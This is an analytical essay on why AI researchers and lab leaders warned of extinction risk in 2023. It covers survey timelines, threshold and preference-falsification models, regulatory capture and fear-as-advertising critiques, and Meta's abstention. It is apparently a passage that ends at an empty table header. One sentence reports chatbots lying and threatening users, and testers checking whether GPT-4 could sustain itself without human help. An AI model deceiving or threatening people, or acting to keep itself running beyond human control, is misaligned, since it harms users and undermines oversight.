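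One weakness of these surveys is that the answers depended on how the questions were asked. Researchers asked for the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of reaching the goal gave answers averaging 17 years away, while those asked for the chance of success by fixed dates gave answers that implied 34 years. When the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task, the expected date was about 70 years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that the sample may also contain too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. But the wording of the main questions stayed the same, so these problems affect comparisons between survey years less than any single date or percentage. Including researchers from more conferences does not seem to have mattered either, since those from the original two gave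 similar answers to the rest.

The October 2023 respondents had also had months to read the pause letter, the extinction statement and the news about Hinton, but the typical researcher's estimate of the danger did not rise.

Later surveys do not allow as clear a comparison. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts, of whom more than three quarters agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but he surveyed them only once. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) followed the same people over time. Its experts expected AI to have a somewhat larger effect on society by 2040 than they had expected nine months earlier. In the spring of 2026, their median forecast gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it did, an even chance of arriving by 2050. The institute used a different definition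 of AGI, so this forecast does not show a retreat from the 2047 estimate.

### Shorter timelines with the same odds

Someone can have good reason to warn more loudly about AI without believing it has become harder to control. Suppose a researcher thinks AGI, if built, has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe soon afterwards. In 2022 she gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2035, and after using GPT-4 she raises that to 40%.

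| | Chance of AGI by 2035 | Chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives | Chance of catastrophe by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| After | 40% | 5% | 2% |

Her estimate of the risk by 2035 has doubled, though she has learned nothing about whether people can control AGI. She might well decide to sign a letter about a problem she ignored when it seemed remote. Bengio described something close to this, and the surveys show a similar pattern.

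Her estimate of the risk by 2035 could rise even if she became more optimistic about control. If she lowered her chance of catastrophe given AGI from 14% to 9%, like the mean in the surveys, that estimate would still go from 2.8% to 3.6%.

However, the doubling depends on the deadline. If she was always sure that somebody would build AGI eventually, the total risk is still 5%, and GPT-4 has only brought it forward. That is a reason for urgency more than for greater fear. But if safety research needs a certain number of years, there is also reason for greater fear, because AGI that arrives earlier would be less safe. If this raised the chance of catastrophe given AGI from 5% to 8%, the risk by 2035 would be 3.2%, more than three times the original figure.

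### What the evidence can explain

The timeline argument fits Hinton and Bengio very well but the lab leaders less well. Legg had not changed his predicted date, and in July 2023 Amodei still described the rate of progress as predictable. GPT-4 may have narrowed Altman's very wide estimate, but in May he told a senator that AGI might still take a long time. Hassabis might have shortened his timeline in 2022 because of what he saw at DeepMind. His interview that November is consistent with this but does not prove it.

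Shared information probably explains much of why so many people besides the lab leaders were ready to listen and sign in the spring of 2023. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) suggests that ChatGPT increased interest and investment in AI, and that concern about existential risk grew because companies were developing the technology faster. On this view, the common cause was a commercial success as much as a scientific result. It also sped up the race among the lab leaders, whether or not they learned anything new about how their models worked.

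The evidence explains the statement's wording much less well. By 30 May 2023 researchers had seen chatbots lie, threaten and give terrible advice, and a few had seen early signs that models might help with biological weapons. None of them had seen a model come close to killing everyone, and OpenAI's outside testers had found GPT-4 unable to sustain itself without human help. The argument that AI could cause extinction still depended on reasoning about machines that did not yet exist, and Altman had published most of that reasoning in February 2015, before OpenAI had trained any models.

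## Was it safer to warn in company?

Anyone who agreed with Altman's 2015 argument could have repeated it, but few prominent people did. Perhaps they thought it was too risky to say so alone, and CAIS made it safer by getting hundreds of people to say it at once.

### The taboo

Krueger, who proposed the statement, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that for most of his time in AI research, human extinction had been "a taboo topic". He said researchers "feared for their careers if they talked about it", and he thought this had delayed the public debate by years.

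Legg remembered similar reactions to AGI. In February 2022 he said on *DeepMind: The Podcast* that 10 or 12 years earlier the whole idea had been "lunatic fringe". Other researchers rolled their eyes and left when he brought it up, and some later applied to DeepMind for jobs. He was talking about whether anyone could build AGI, not whether it would kill people, but researchers who walked away from that conversation were unlikely to discuss extinction. Legg added that fewer people rolled their eyes each year, so the stigma was already fading nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

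CAIS acknowledged in its preamble that such concerns were hard to voice, and DW quoted its aim to "overcome this obstacle and open up discussion". Hendrycks had called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders, though he did not say which ones. He also told Roose that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", when many of their colleagues would privately admit to the same worry.

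These witnesses all took the risk seriously, and people with an unpopular opinion may overestimate how many others secretly share it. Krueger talked about extinction for years and still became an assistant professor at Cambridge, which suggests that researchers could break the taboo without ending their careers. But anyone whose career had ended that way would have been less likely to appear before a parliamentary committee.

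Krueger had also given a different explanation in his New Scientist article. He wrote that by 2012 the field had been through several rounds of hype, and most researchers had stopped asking "what if we succeed at replicating human intelligence?" They worked on narrower tasks such as self-driving cars. When outsiders raised the danger, researchers dismissed it as science fiction, often without knowing the arguments. If most researchers had never considered the arguments, few were hiding worries that CAIS could bring out.

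Anonymous surveys are the best available evidence of how much private worry there was. In the AI Impacts survey of summer 2022, 48% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, while a quarter put the chance at zero. The share who gave it at least a 50% chance had risen from 3% in 2016 to 9%, according to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* Few of the worried researchers seem to have been saying so in public, since Krueger asked in April 2023 why more experts weren't speaking up.

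Researchers' private estimates hardly changed over the next year, while public warnings multiplied. We would expect this if people had become more willing to speak without becoming more afraid. But people can also form an opinion only when they answer a survey. A researcher who has never thought about extinction still has to enter a number, and 5% or 10% is a natural choice for someone who thinks it unlikely but isn't sure. Many of the 48% probably had a mild worry they had never examined, rather than a fear they were hiding.

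### How people who agree can all stay silent

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used preference falsification, the hiding of one's real view, to explain why revolutions surprise even the people who lead them. In his account, people who dislike a government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak, so neither foreign spies nor their neighbours can tell how many of them there are. In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position to be very secure, and 16 months later he had fled the country. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, the revolution's leader, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Kuran's later article on the fall of communism, *Now out of Never*, makes the same point about East Europeans, who misled everyone, "including themselves", by hiding their views.

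In Kuran's model, a person chooses what to say by adding up two things:

V = R(y) + N(y | x)

Here x is the person's private view and y is the view they state. R is the benefit to their reputation from stating y, which grows as more people also state y. N is the value they put on their integrity, and it falls as y moves away from x.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an executive privately believes that AI might kill everyone. She would lose 3 units of self-respect by keeping quiet, or 6 units of reputation by speaking alone. Each respected person who also speaks reduces her loss of reputation by 1.5 units. With one other speaker, she would still lose 4.5 units by speaking, so she stays silent. With two, she would lose 3, no more than by keeping quiet, so she is willing to speak.

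The number of companions she needs can change with the risk of speaking or with her fear of AI. If her company becomes famous and speaking alone would now do her 9 units of harm, she needs four companions instead of two, though her opinion of AI is the same. If a new model frightens her, so that staying silent does her 4.5 units of harm, she needs only one. Someone who sees her speak cannot tell whether she became more afraid or found more companions.

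In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) defined a person's threshold as the number of others they need to see act before they will. He imagined 100 people in a square with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, and soon all 100 are rioting. If we replace the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2, the riot stops after one window. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would report a mob of radicals in one case and a lone troublemaker in the other. Granovetter concluded that inferring what individuals want from what a group does is hazardous.

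The same reasoning applies to a small group of executives. Suppose five are privately worried, but will speak only if at least 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4 others do, respectively. Nobody will go first, so all five stay silent, and each may conclude that the others aren't worried. If an organiser then publishes all five names at once, each executive has four companions, which is enough for even the most cautious, although nobody's beliefs about AI have changed.

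| What happens | Thresholds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 | All five stay silent |
| The boldest becomes willing to speak alone | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 | He speaks and nobody follows |
| A respected outsider speaks first | 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 | All five follow, over several rounds |
| New evidence lowers every threshold by one | 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 | All five speak, over several rounds |
| An organiser publishes all the names together | 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 | All five speak on the same day |

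Altman's 2015 blog post looks like the case in which the boldest speaks and nobody follows. Hinton could have been the respected outsider after he left Google. The organiser only has to persuade the three boldest executives to appear together. Each of them then has two companions, the fourth executive can see three names, and the fifth can see four. CAIS may have worked this way, but the order in which the lab leaders signed is unknown.

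Real people do not follow their thresholds so exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited Granovetter's model and found that when individuals behave a little randomly, the group's outcome depends less on its exact mix of thresholds. An executive may say too much in an interview, and that could be enough to prompt the others to speak. Lab leaders give many interviews, so thresholds alone poorly explain a silence that lasts for years.

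### Herding and cascades

The five executives say what they already believe, whereas an executive who was only herding would sign because the others had, even if he privately thought the idea of extinction absurd.

Company can also change what people believe. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Kuran and Sunstein describe a process they call an availability cascade. People tend to judge a danger more likely when it comes to mind easily, so each time somebody repeats a warning, it seems more plausible and more people repeat it. Some of them are learning from what others appear to believe, and some want approval. Unlike safety in numbers, a cascade makes people more afraid, whether or not the danger is real.

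Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start such a cascade "availability entrepreneurs", and the term fits Krueger and Hendrycks quite well. It need not be an insult, since Kuran and Sunstein point out that the motives may be altruistic and that such campaigns often get people to discuss a problem they have neglected. They also say it is not irrational to rely on other people's judgment when you know little about a risk yourself, as Senator Blumenthal did in July.

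Their examples of successful campaigns involve events that people could picture, such as the Chernobyl accident. Extinction caused by AI has no such precedent. The statement's comparison with pandemics may have helped, since its readers had just lived through one.

### What the public thought

The extinction statement probably did not set off an availability cascade among the public, since that should have left more people afraid at the end of 2023 than in the spring. On 3 April, according to YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI...* (2023), 46% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. The figure was 43% when YouGov repeated the question on 20 November, after the statement, both Senate hearings and the Bletchley summit. The small fall may be partly noise, but with 20,810 respondents in April and 1,989 in November,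 the polls would probably have detected a large rise.

Other pollsters asked different questions that year, so the rows below don't form a trend.

| Date of poll in 2023 | Source | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26–30 January | Monmouth University (2023) | They were at least somewhat worried that AI could threaten the human race's existence | 55% |
| 3 April | YouGov | They were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race | 46% |
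| 7–11 April | YouGov | The same, with different questions before it | 46% |
| 9–15 May | The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity's future* (2023), on a Reuters/Ipsos poll | AI threatens humanity's future | 61% |
| July | Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, on a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute | They agreed with the extinction statement | 70% |
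| 20 November | YouGov | They were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race | 43% |

YouGov ran its second April poll because critics had objected that the first mentioned the pause letter's "profound risks" before asking about extinction. The second poll got the same result, even though it mentioned the pause later and let respondents say that it was impossible for AI to end the human race, as 10% did.

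That poll also asked about eight other ways humanity could end. AI ranked fifth among respondents' worries, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. A quarter of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion, so people evidently don't need much conviction to tell a pollster they are concerned.

Still, the public had been willing to entertain the idea for some time. When Monmouth University asked its question in April 2015, two months after Altman's blog post, 44% of Americans were at least somewhat worried. The share had risen to 55% when the university asked again in January 2023, but that year's statements had hardly begun, so most of the rise probably had other causes.

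The Center for AI Safety cited the 61% figure in its press release and said that the statement "affirms growing public sentiment". This is slightly at odds with the statement's preamble about how hard such concerns are to voice. If most Americans already saw a threat to humanity's future, it is unclear whose reaction a chief executive had to fear.

He might have feared the reporters, officials, investors and other researchers he dealt with at work. In the spring of 2023, the White House press secretary laughed at the question about everyone dying, while nearly half the public told YouGov they were concerned about it. Insiders can keep treating an idea as ridiculous when much of the public doesn't, and an executive who spends his days with insiders may not notice. If so, the polls were useful to CAIS in much the same way as the signatures, because both showed people that their concern was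 more widely shared than they had thought.

### The leaders who had already spoken

The safety-in-numbers explanation fits Altman and Legg least well, because both had already published warnings of extinction on their own. But they had less to lose then. Legg's company was about a year old in 2011, and Altman did not yet have a lab in 2015. By 2023, Altman had customers, investors and many reporters listening to him, so he might have wanted others to join him in a warning he had once given alone. In the invented example, he would be the executive whose risk in speaking rose from 6 to 9.

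But Altman gave his "lights out" warning on his own in January 2023, four months before the statement. He gave it to a room of venture capitalists, and investors' opinions mattered a good deal to his company.

Hassabis is a better candidate. On his own he had spoken of damage to civilization, and he endorsed the word "extinction" only along with hundreds of others. Sebastian Mallaby, whom Yascha Mounk interviewed about his book on DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, quotes Hassabis as saying that he "thought long and hard about signing that one". Unlike Altman and Amodei, Hassabis ran a lab that belonged to a much larger company, Google, which Hinton had just left so that he could speak freely. Hassabis wanted to stay, and signing a sentence that executives at rival companies had also signed was a fairly safe way to speak.

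If the leaders had been holding back only for lack of company, they should have become bolder after signing, because the signatures stayed public and anyone who mentioned extinction again could point to the others. Amodei did something like this in his written testimony in July, but Altman did not when he answered the senators' questions in June, and in October Hassabis chose a milder comparison, with climate change. Perhaps they had other reasons to be careful, such as concerns about customers and regulators, that signing together did not remove.

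Kuran's model also fits ordinary people better than chief executives. He assumes that one person has almost no effect on the outcome, so people care only about their reputation and their integrity. That is reasonable for an Iranian shopkeeper in 1978 or a professor who was one of more than 350 signatories. Altman could expect his signature to affect how governments treated the whole industry, so he had reasons to sign or refuse that were unrelated to feeling safe.

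Altman may also have needed different co-signers than a professor would. A professor who fears ridicule is safer with every respected name on the list, but a chief executive who fears losing customers or recruits to a competitor needs the competitors to sign. For Altman, that meant chiefly Hassabis and Amodei. Once they had signed, neither could easily present his own company as the one with nothing to worry about. This kind of safety is commercial, and it could matter even if no one had been hiding a belief.

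### Whose silence was broken?

A researcher's career is much easier to damage than a chief executive's. Granovetter made a similar point about strikes, arguing that teachers without tenure should need to see more colleagues walk out before they join, because a school can get rid of them more easily. Altman and Legg needed nobody's permission to write about extinction, but a doctoral student in 2015 needed a supervisor to approve the topic and, a few years later, a hiring committee to take it seriously.

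At DeepMind the taboo seems to have been weak, or even reversed. Besides testing job applicants' reactions to AGI, Legg had by 2023 started an internal group for people interested in the subject. TIME reported that it had around 600 members, about a quarter of the company's employees. Employees who thought the subject silly may have been the ones hiding their views. Kuran and Sunstein describe how people endorse what they take to be the dominant view to win approval, and people could do this by expressing worry about AI as easily as by expressing scepticism. This complicates Hendrycks's remark about private concern, because an employee who confides his fears to a worried colleague may also be trying to fit in.

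Lila Ibrahim, the DeepMind executive whose conversations with Legg had made her worry for her children, fits Hendrycks's description better than Altman does. She also signed the statement, according to Fortune (2026). She was not known for warning about AI, and few people outside the company would have had reason to ask her about it. Senior people like her at several companies signed, and they may have been the industry leaders Hendrycks had in mind. A chief executive's signature probably mattered more to them than professors' signatures, since nobody at DeepMind could easily call the subject embarrassing once Hassabis had signed.

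This kind of protection passes from leaders to the people who work for them. An executive who had little to fear for his own career could still make it safer for his staff to speak, and Hinton and Bengio could do the same for students around the world. It is less obvious how staff and students could protect him. Most of the published signatories were professors, many of whom already had secure jobs, so the list is weak evidence of whether junior researchers felt any safer. Finding out would have required asking them what they dared to say before and after May 2023.

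Some people thought the statement was not enough. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, thinks people overestimate the risk of speaking plainly. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) describes a dinner with an elected official at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries, including "superintelligence wiping us completely off the map", perhaps starting within three years.

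If Soares was right about his guests, they had been hiding their fear from someone who shared it. He had a book to sell, and he admits that some of his friends think officials just tell visitors like him what they want to hear. But he reports that members of Congress who praised the book in private would not endorse it in public, even though they could already point to Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three frontier labs. Politicians answer to voters and party leaders, so they probably need other politicians to go first, and very few were on CAIS's list.

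## Did commercial and political interests decide who warned?

Critics suspected the lab leaders' motives before CAIS published the extinction statement. The Economist's *Why tech giants want to strangle AI with red tape* (2023) came out three days before it, and two months earlier a Los Angeles Times columnist had accused OpenAI of selling fear. If such critics were right, a company's market position should predict whether its leaders signed. It does so fairly well for Meta but badly for several other companies.

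### Rules that suit the leader

Regulation can help the companies it applies to. Suppose a licence to train large models costs any company $20 million a year in lawyers, testers and security staff. A company with a budget of $2 billion would spend 1% of it on the licence, while a start-up with $100 million would spend 20% and might never find investors. The large company could be glad to pay if the licence held back smaller competitors.

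Altman asked the Senate for such licences on 16 May. Six days later, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, proposed an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It said the authority should be able to inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits, and restrict how companies release their systems. The authority should concentrate on existential risk and let individual countries decide questions such as what an AI may say.

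They also wanted companies and open-source projects to be free to build weaker models without licences or audits. The start-up in the example would then pay nothing unless it tried to build one of the world's most powerful systems, so the plan was poorly suited to crushing small competitors. They suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how fast the best AI could improve each year, though they gave no rate or date. Such a limit would have hurt OpenAI itself, because it would have held back whoever was in front and given everyone else time to catch up.

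The plan was a greater threat to companies that release open models, whose files anyone can download and run. An authority can order OpenAI to withdraw a model that runs only on computers OpenAI controls, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Open release might therefore have become impossible above the threshold. In September the venture capitalist Bill Gurley said that the companies "running to meet with" the government were spreading a negative message about open-source AI because they knew it was "their biggest threat", as Fortune (2023) reported. Gurley had an interest too, because venture capitalists invest in newcomers.

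OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels looks worse for the company. For *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) used freedom of information requests to obtain documents about the company's dealings with the European Commission. The EU was drafting its AI Act, which would put strict duties, including human oversight, on "high risk" systems. In June 2022 three OpenAI employees told officials they worried that general-purpose models would fall into that category by default. In a seven-page paper that September, the company wrote, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," but conceded that people could put the model to high-risk uses.

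In the paper, OpenAI also asked the EU to drop an amendment covering systems whose text or images people could mistake for human work. The European Parliament left the amendment out of the version of the Act it approved on 14 June 2023. That version gave the makers of powerful general models a shorter list of duties, such as assessing risks and disclosing whether they had trained on copyrighted material. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for much the same thing, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI influenced the outcome. OpenAI replied that it had written the paper at the request of policymakers and supported the EU's goals.

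Altman made the contrast more obvious in May, when he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He took this back within days. Daniel Leufer, an analyst at the digital rights group Access Now, complained to Perrigo that the company asked politicians for regulation but said no to making its own safety measures a legal minimum.

In Brussels OpenAI was trying to make the rules cheaper, which would also have helped start-ups with general models. This does not fit the simplest account of regulatory capture, in which a large company wants expensive rules that its competitors can't afford. OpenAI consistently preferred rules for future systems to rules for the products it was selling. In the 22 May post, Altman and his co-founders wrote that the risks of existing systems "feel commensurate with other Internet technologies". A company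 would say this whether it sincerely feared only much stronger models or wanted to sell its current ones without interference. Its response to a binding rule that would soon cost it money would help distinguish the two motives. The AI Act was the closest thing to such a test in 2023, and OpenAI worked to reduce the cost.

### Fear as advertising

The Los Angeles Times columnist Brian Merchant wrote in March that for someone in Altman's position, "apocalyptic doomsaying about the terrifying power of AI ...". His newspaper's *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) repeated the line on the day of the extinction statement. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* quotes his view that OpenAI did not need to worry about scaring off customers "when what you're selling is the fearsome power that your service promises".

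In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Is OpenAI Cultivating Fear to Sell AI?*, Merchant explained how frightening talk might help sell AI. He said managers who hear that AI is about to remake the world worry about being left behind, so they buy it before they know whether it is useful to them. A frightening remark also gets a chief executive into the news, which leads to more interviews and more frightening remarks. Altman had just told ABC News that people should be happy he was "a little bit scared" of his own technology. Merchant did not claim that anyone had planned this, and said he didn't know how deliberate it was.

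Hendrix countered that OpenAI had published papers on the dangers of its technology, from disinformation to lost jobs, whereas social media executives had discussed the dangers of theirs only after about two decades and many subpoenas. Merchant gave the company some credit for this, but asked why it was making its most apocalyptic claims just as it stood to make the most money.

At least in Altman's case, commercial and political interests don't explain the warnings. He made his most apocalyptic claims in 2015, before OpenAI existed, and was more restrained once he had a product to sell.

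The same criticism returned after CAIS published the statement. Wong (2023) asked several researchers about it for *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR*, an article in the Atlantic. "It makes the product seem more powerful," said Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. Wong added that a warning could also protect a company from blame, because its leaders could later say that they had begged for regulation. François Chollet, an AI researcher, told Will Heaven of MIT Technology Review that if you want people to think your work is powerful, "it's a good idea to make them fear it". The blogger Low (2023) reposted Heaven's article as *The Reason Extinction Risk Has Become AI's Biggest Meme*. Chollet worked at Google, and several of its executives had just signed the statement, so he was not repeating his employer's position.

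The extinction statement would have been an odd advertisement, though, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it, which gave customers no reason to choose one over the others. It may have advertised AI in general, but in that case Amazon and Meta had just as much reason to sign. Companies could also excite investors without mentioning extinction. CIO Dive's report on the statement noted that large companies' share prices had been rising when they announced AI projects.

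Altman also passed up a good opportunity to advertise when Blumenthal read Altman's 2015 warning aloud on camera and he responded by talking about jobs. Alarm may work better on investors or recruits. A newspaper column quoted in *The EmpAIre Strikes Back* suggests that it helps labs compete for engineers from a culture "steeped in this type of doomerism". That is plausible, but if many of the best engineers were already worried about AI, some of the executives who came from the same culture probably were too.

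### Future dangers and present ones

Rules about biased hiring software would cost AI companies money immediately, while rules about superintelligence would cost them very little until somebody was close to building it. Jenna Burrell, director of research at the institute Data & Society, told Heaven she suspected that "the threat of genuine regulatory constraints has pushed people to take a position". She thought that talking about existential risk allowed companies to agree with regulators that AI was dangerous without putting their business at risk.

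Meredith Whittaker made this argument most forcefully. She is president of the messaging service Signal and co-founded the AI Now Institute, which studies the policy implications of AI. She told Wong that companies were using a "ghost story" to take over the discussion of what regulation was for. She called the idea of a new agency "warmed-up leftovers" because she had sat through the same conversation in 2015. She thought the companies would shape any such agency and then hollow it out.

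Deborah Raji, who studies bias in algorithms, added that a new agency would take decades to have much effect, and that the extinction story drew attention away from problems people could start on now. The critics' examples included facial recognition that works badly on black faces, chatbots that give wrong medical advice, and fake pornography of real people. Their remedies needed no new agency. Governments could make companies document their training data, or enforce existing laws. Albert Fox Cahn, who runs a group that campaigns against mass surveillance, pointed out that a shop that systematically targets black customers is breaking civil rights law, and saw no reason to treat an algorithm differently.

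Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published on the day of the statement, that the greatest risks in the history of technology had come from the people who controlled it. If that is true of AI, a policy that leaves the most powerful systems with a few licensed companies could make the problem worse.

The claim that the warnings distracted from present harms is separate from the claim about the motive for them, and the evidence for it is weak, at least for 2023. Senators spent most of the May hearing on jobs, elections, copyright and privacy, with Altman's encouragement. Two weeks after the extinction statement, the European Parliament approved its version of the AI Act, which included duties on illegal content and copyright unrelated to extinction. CAIS wrote in its press release that it was "crucial" to address the harm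 people were already suffering. That was easy to write, but a group trying to change the subject would have had no need to mention it. Lawmakers might have done more about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction, but it is hard to find a bill they dropped because of it.

Meta had the most to gain from distracting regulators. It had been through years of scandals over misinformation and privacy, and The Economist reported that same week that it had been fined €1.2 billion. If executives had been looking for a distant danger to occupy regulators, Meta's should have been the first to sign, but CAIS specifically noted that they had not.

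### Sincere and useful

The usual reply to all three charges is that most of the signatories were professors, who weren't selling AI products. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the companies invented the danger. Professors do have their own interests, since grants and invitations tend to go to people who work on fashionable concerns, but that would be a strange explanation for why Bill McKibben or a scholar of nuclear weapons signed.

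The reply is a weaker defence of the chief executives, because one person's sincerity does not establish another's. It also does not answer the criticism in TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*, which is that the worriers may have reached their conclusions in good faith, but companies with plenty to gain made them famous. On the day of the statement, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz speculated about a more direct connection, saying that it was unclear who funded CAIS and that the campaign might be linked to the executives' calls for regulation. The Los Angeles Times could not get an immediate answer from CAIS about its funding.

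A better defence is that Altman and Legg had warned of extinction before they had products to advertise or a licence to ask for, so their beliefs cannot have come from commercial interest. Commercial interest could still have affected when they repeated their warnings, and Brockman's email about the "moral high ground" suggests that OpenAI's leaders knew a warning could be useful.

Bender had a harder question for people who accept that the executives were sincere: "If you think this is so dangerous, why are you still building it?" Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had tried to answer it on 22 May. They thought the benefits would be enormous, and that stopping superintelligence would take something like "a global surveillance regime", which might fail anyway. Altman had told Musk essentially the same thing in 2015. The answer is coherent, but anyone who accepts it can keep warning and building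 indefinitely, so outsiders could observe very little that would count against Altman's sincerity.

### What governments asked for

Politicians scheduled three of the occasions on which lab leaders discussed AI's dangers that May, starting with a White House meeting on 4 May. According to Tech Newsday's *White House schedules meeting with top AI CEOs*, the White House invited the chief executives to an open discussion of the risks of "current and near-term" AI. The White House readout describes a conversation about companies' openness with the public, how to test their systems, and how to protect those systems from attackers. It mentions risks to safety, civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values, but doesn't contain the words "extinction" or "existential". It lists Pichai as the only attendee from Google, so Roose was probably wrong to place Hassabis at the meeting.

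Twenty days later, and eight days after the Senate hearing, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis met Sunak in Downing Street. The UK Government reported that they had discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". They also discussed voluntary steps the labs were considering, and the three men agreed to work closely with a new British taskforce with £100 million in initial funding.

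The difference between the texts probably reflects what each government wanted to publish, since Altman and Amodei are unlikely to have become more worried between the two meetings. The Biden administration had spent two years on civil rights and AI, and its readout refers to that earlier work. Sunak wanted Britain to lead international discussions on AI safety, and his government's text calls the country "well placed" to do so. A danger to the whole world suited that ambition much better than biased hiring software, which each country could deal with alone. So politicians also had interests in the choice of subject, though critics paid much less attention to theirs.

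In the voluntary commitments of July, the seven companies promised, among other things, to have outsiders test their models before release and to develop ways of marking content made by AI. The commitments did not mention extinction, and the White House brought together a wider group of companies than CAIS had, including Meta and Amazon.

Officials' invitations explain much of the timing. When several chief executives discuss the same danger in the same month, it may only be because someone asked them all about it. Companies that expected new rules also had reason to make their proposals early. Microsoft published its own a week before two of its executives signed the CAIS statement. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that these proposals covered critical infrastructure and labels for computer-made images and videos, topics far removed from human extinction.

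But governments did not start the warnings. Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic had all issued theirs by March without any official asking, and as far as anyone knows, nobody in government requested OpenAI's post of 22 May or the CAIS statement. The warnings also influenced governments. Lazar and colleagues noted on 30 May that Downing Street had already invoked the risk of extinction and that a White House strategy document had mentioned it. Officials had presumably picked up the subject from the people who had been warning about it since the winter.

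### The companies that stayed out

Meta's researchers could see all the public evidence, and they were training large models themselves. Their most prominent scientist, LeCun, looked at the same evidence as Hinton and Bengio and called the idea that a superintelligent AI would take over the world "preposterously ridiculous". *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* (2023) also quotes him calling the worry that machines would seize all the world's resources to make paper clips "just insane".

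LeCun had technical reasons for this. He did not think language models like GPT-4 would lead to human-level intelligence, however large they became. He expected it to come from a different kind of system, which would choose its actions to satisfy goals and limits its designers had built in, and he thought such a system could be safe and under human control. In a public debate with Bengio that year, he argued that if AI turned out to be dangerous, people would not build it.

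Meta had about as much commercial reason to dismiss the risk of extinction as OpenAI had to talk about it. In 2023 Meta was giving researchers the files of its LLaMA models, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic mostly kept theirs private. Meta made its money from advertising, so it could afford to give models away, and it stood to gain if outsiders improved them or if competitors had to charge less. Requiring licences for the most powerful models would have put this strategy at risk.

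LeCun accused his opponents of self-interest on 29 October, three days before the Bletchley summit. "Altman, Hassabis, and Amodei are the ones doing massive corporate lobbying," he wrote, in a post that DailyAI reproduces. He said they were attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry" and that Hinton and Bengio were only supplying them with arguments. If they succeeded, he said, a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control AI, and through it what everyone reads and watches. He also blamed the calls for regulation on a "superiority complex" in companies that thought only they could be trusted, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*.

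Hassabis replied two days later. "I pretty much disagree with most of those comments from Yann," he told CNBC, whose report NBC Chicago carried as *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*. He denied that DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture and described three kinds of risk: present harms such as deepfakes and bias, misuse by "bad actors", and AGI that people might not be able to control. He wanted to start work on the third well before "the eve of some of these dangerous things happening". He said little about lobbying, but he described misuse as a question of who has access to the systems. He and LeCun disagreed about exactly that, because a company that releases an open model gives everyone access.

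Hassabis later gave Mallaby, his biographer, a fuller answer. He agreed that there might be a safe way to build AI, but he did not see why that should reassure anybody, since no one yet knew what it was and LeCun could not stop half the world from building AI some other way. He also said that the extinction statement would not have been necessary if people like LeCun had not been telling everyone there was nothing to worry about. He would have liked an extra sentence about AI's benefits, but he signed because he wanted credible people on record against the idea that there was no risk at all. He was recalling this after years of argument with LeCun, and may have made his reasons sound neater than they were. If his account is accurate, one of the three chief executives signed partly to answer a competitor's chief scientist, and Meta's position helped to bring about the statement, which Meta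 did not join.

LeCun's views do not depend entirely on Meta's interests. Zuckerberg had dismissed Musk's fears by 2016, about seven years before the company had LLaMA to protect. Fortune (2026) reported that LeCun still said in January 2026, after leaving Meta to start his own company, that language models were not a path to human-level intelligence. His company works on the alternative he favours, so he has a new interest in being right. People with no stake in open models doubted the danger too. Whittaker told Heaven there was no more evidence for it than there had been in 1950. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI lab, kept an open mind but still struggled to see how AI could lead to extinction.

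### What interest predicts

The capture and advertising explanations predict different signatories. If leaders wanted rules that only big companies could afford to follow, we would expect big companies with closed models to sign, and newcomers and companies with open models to refuse. If leaders wanted to advertise AI's power, we would expect everyone selling AI to sign.

| Company or person | Position in 2023 | What its leaders did | Fits capture? | Fits advertising? |
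|---|---|---|---|---|
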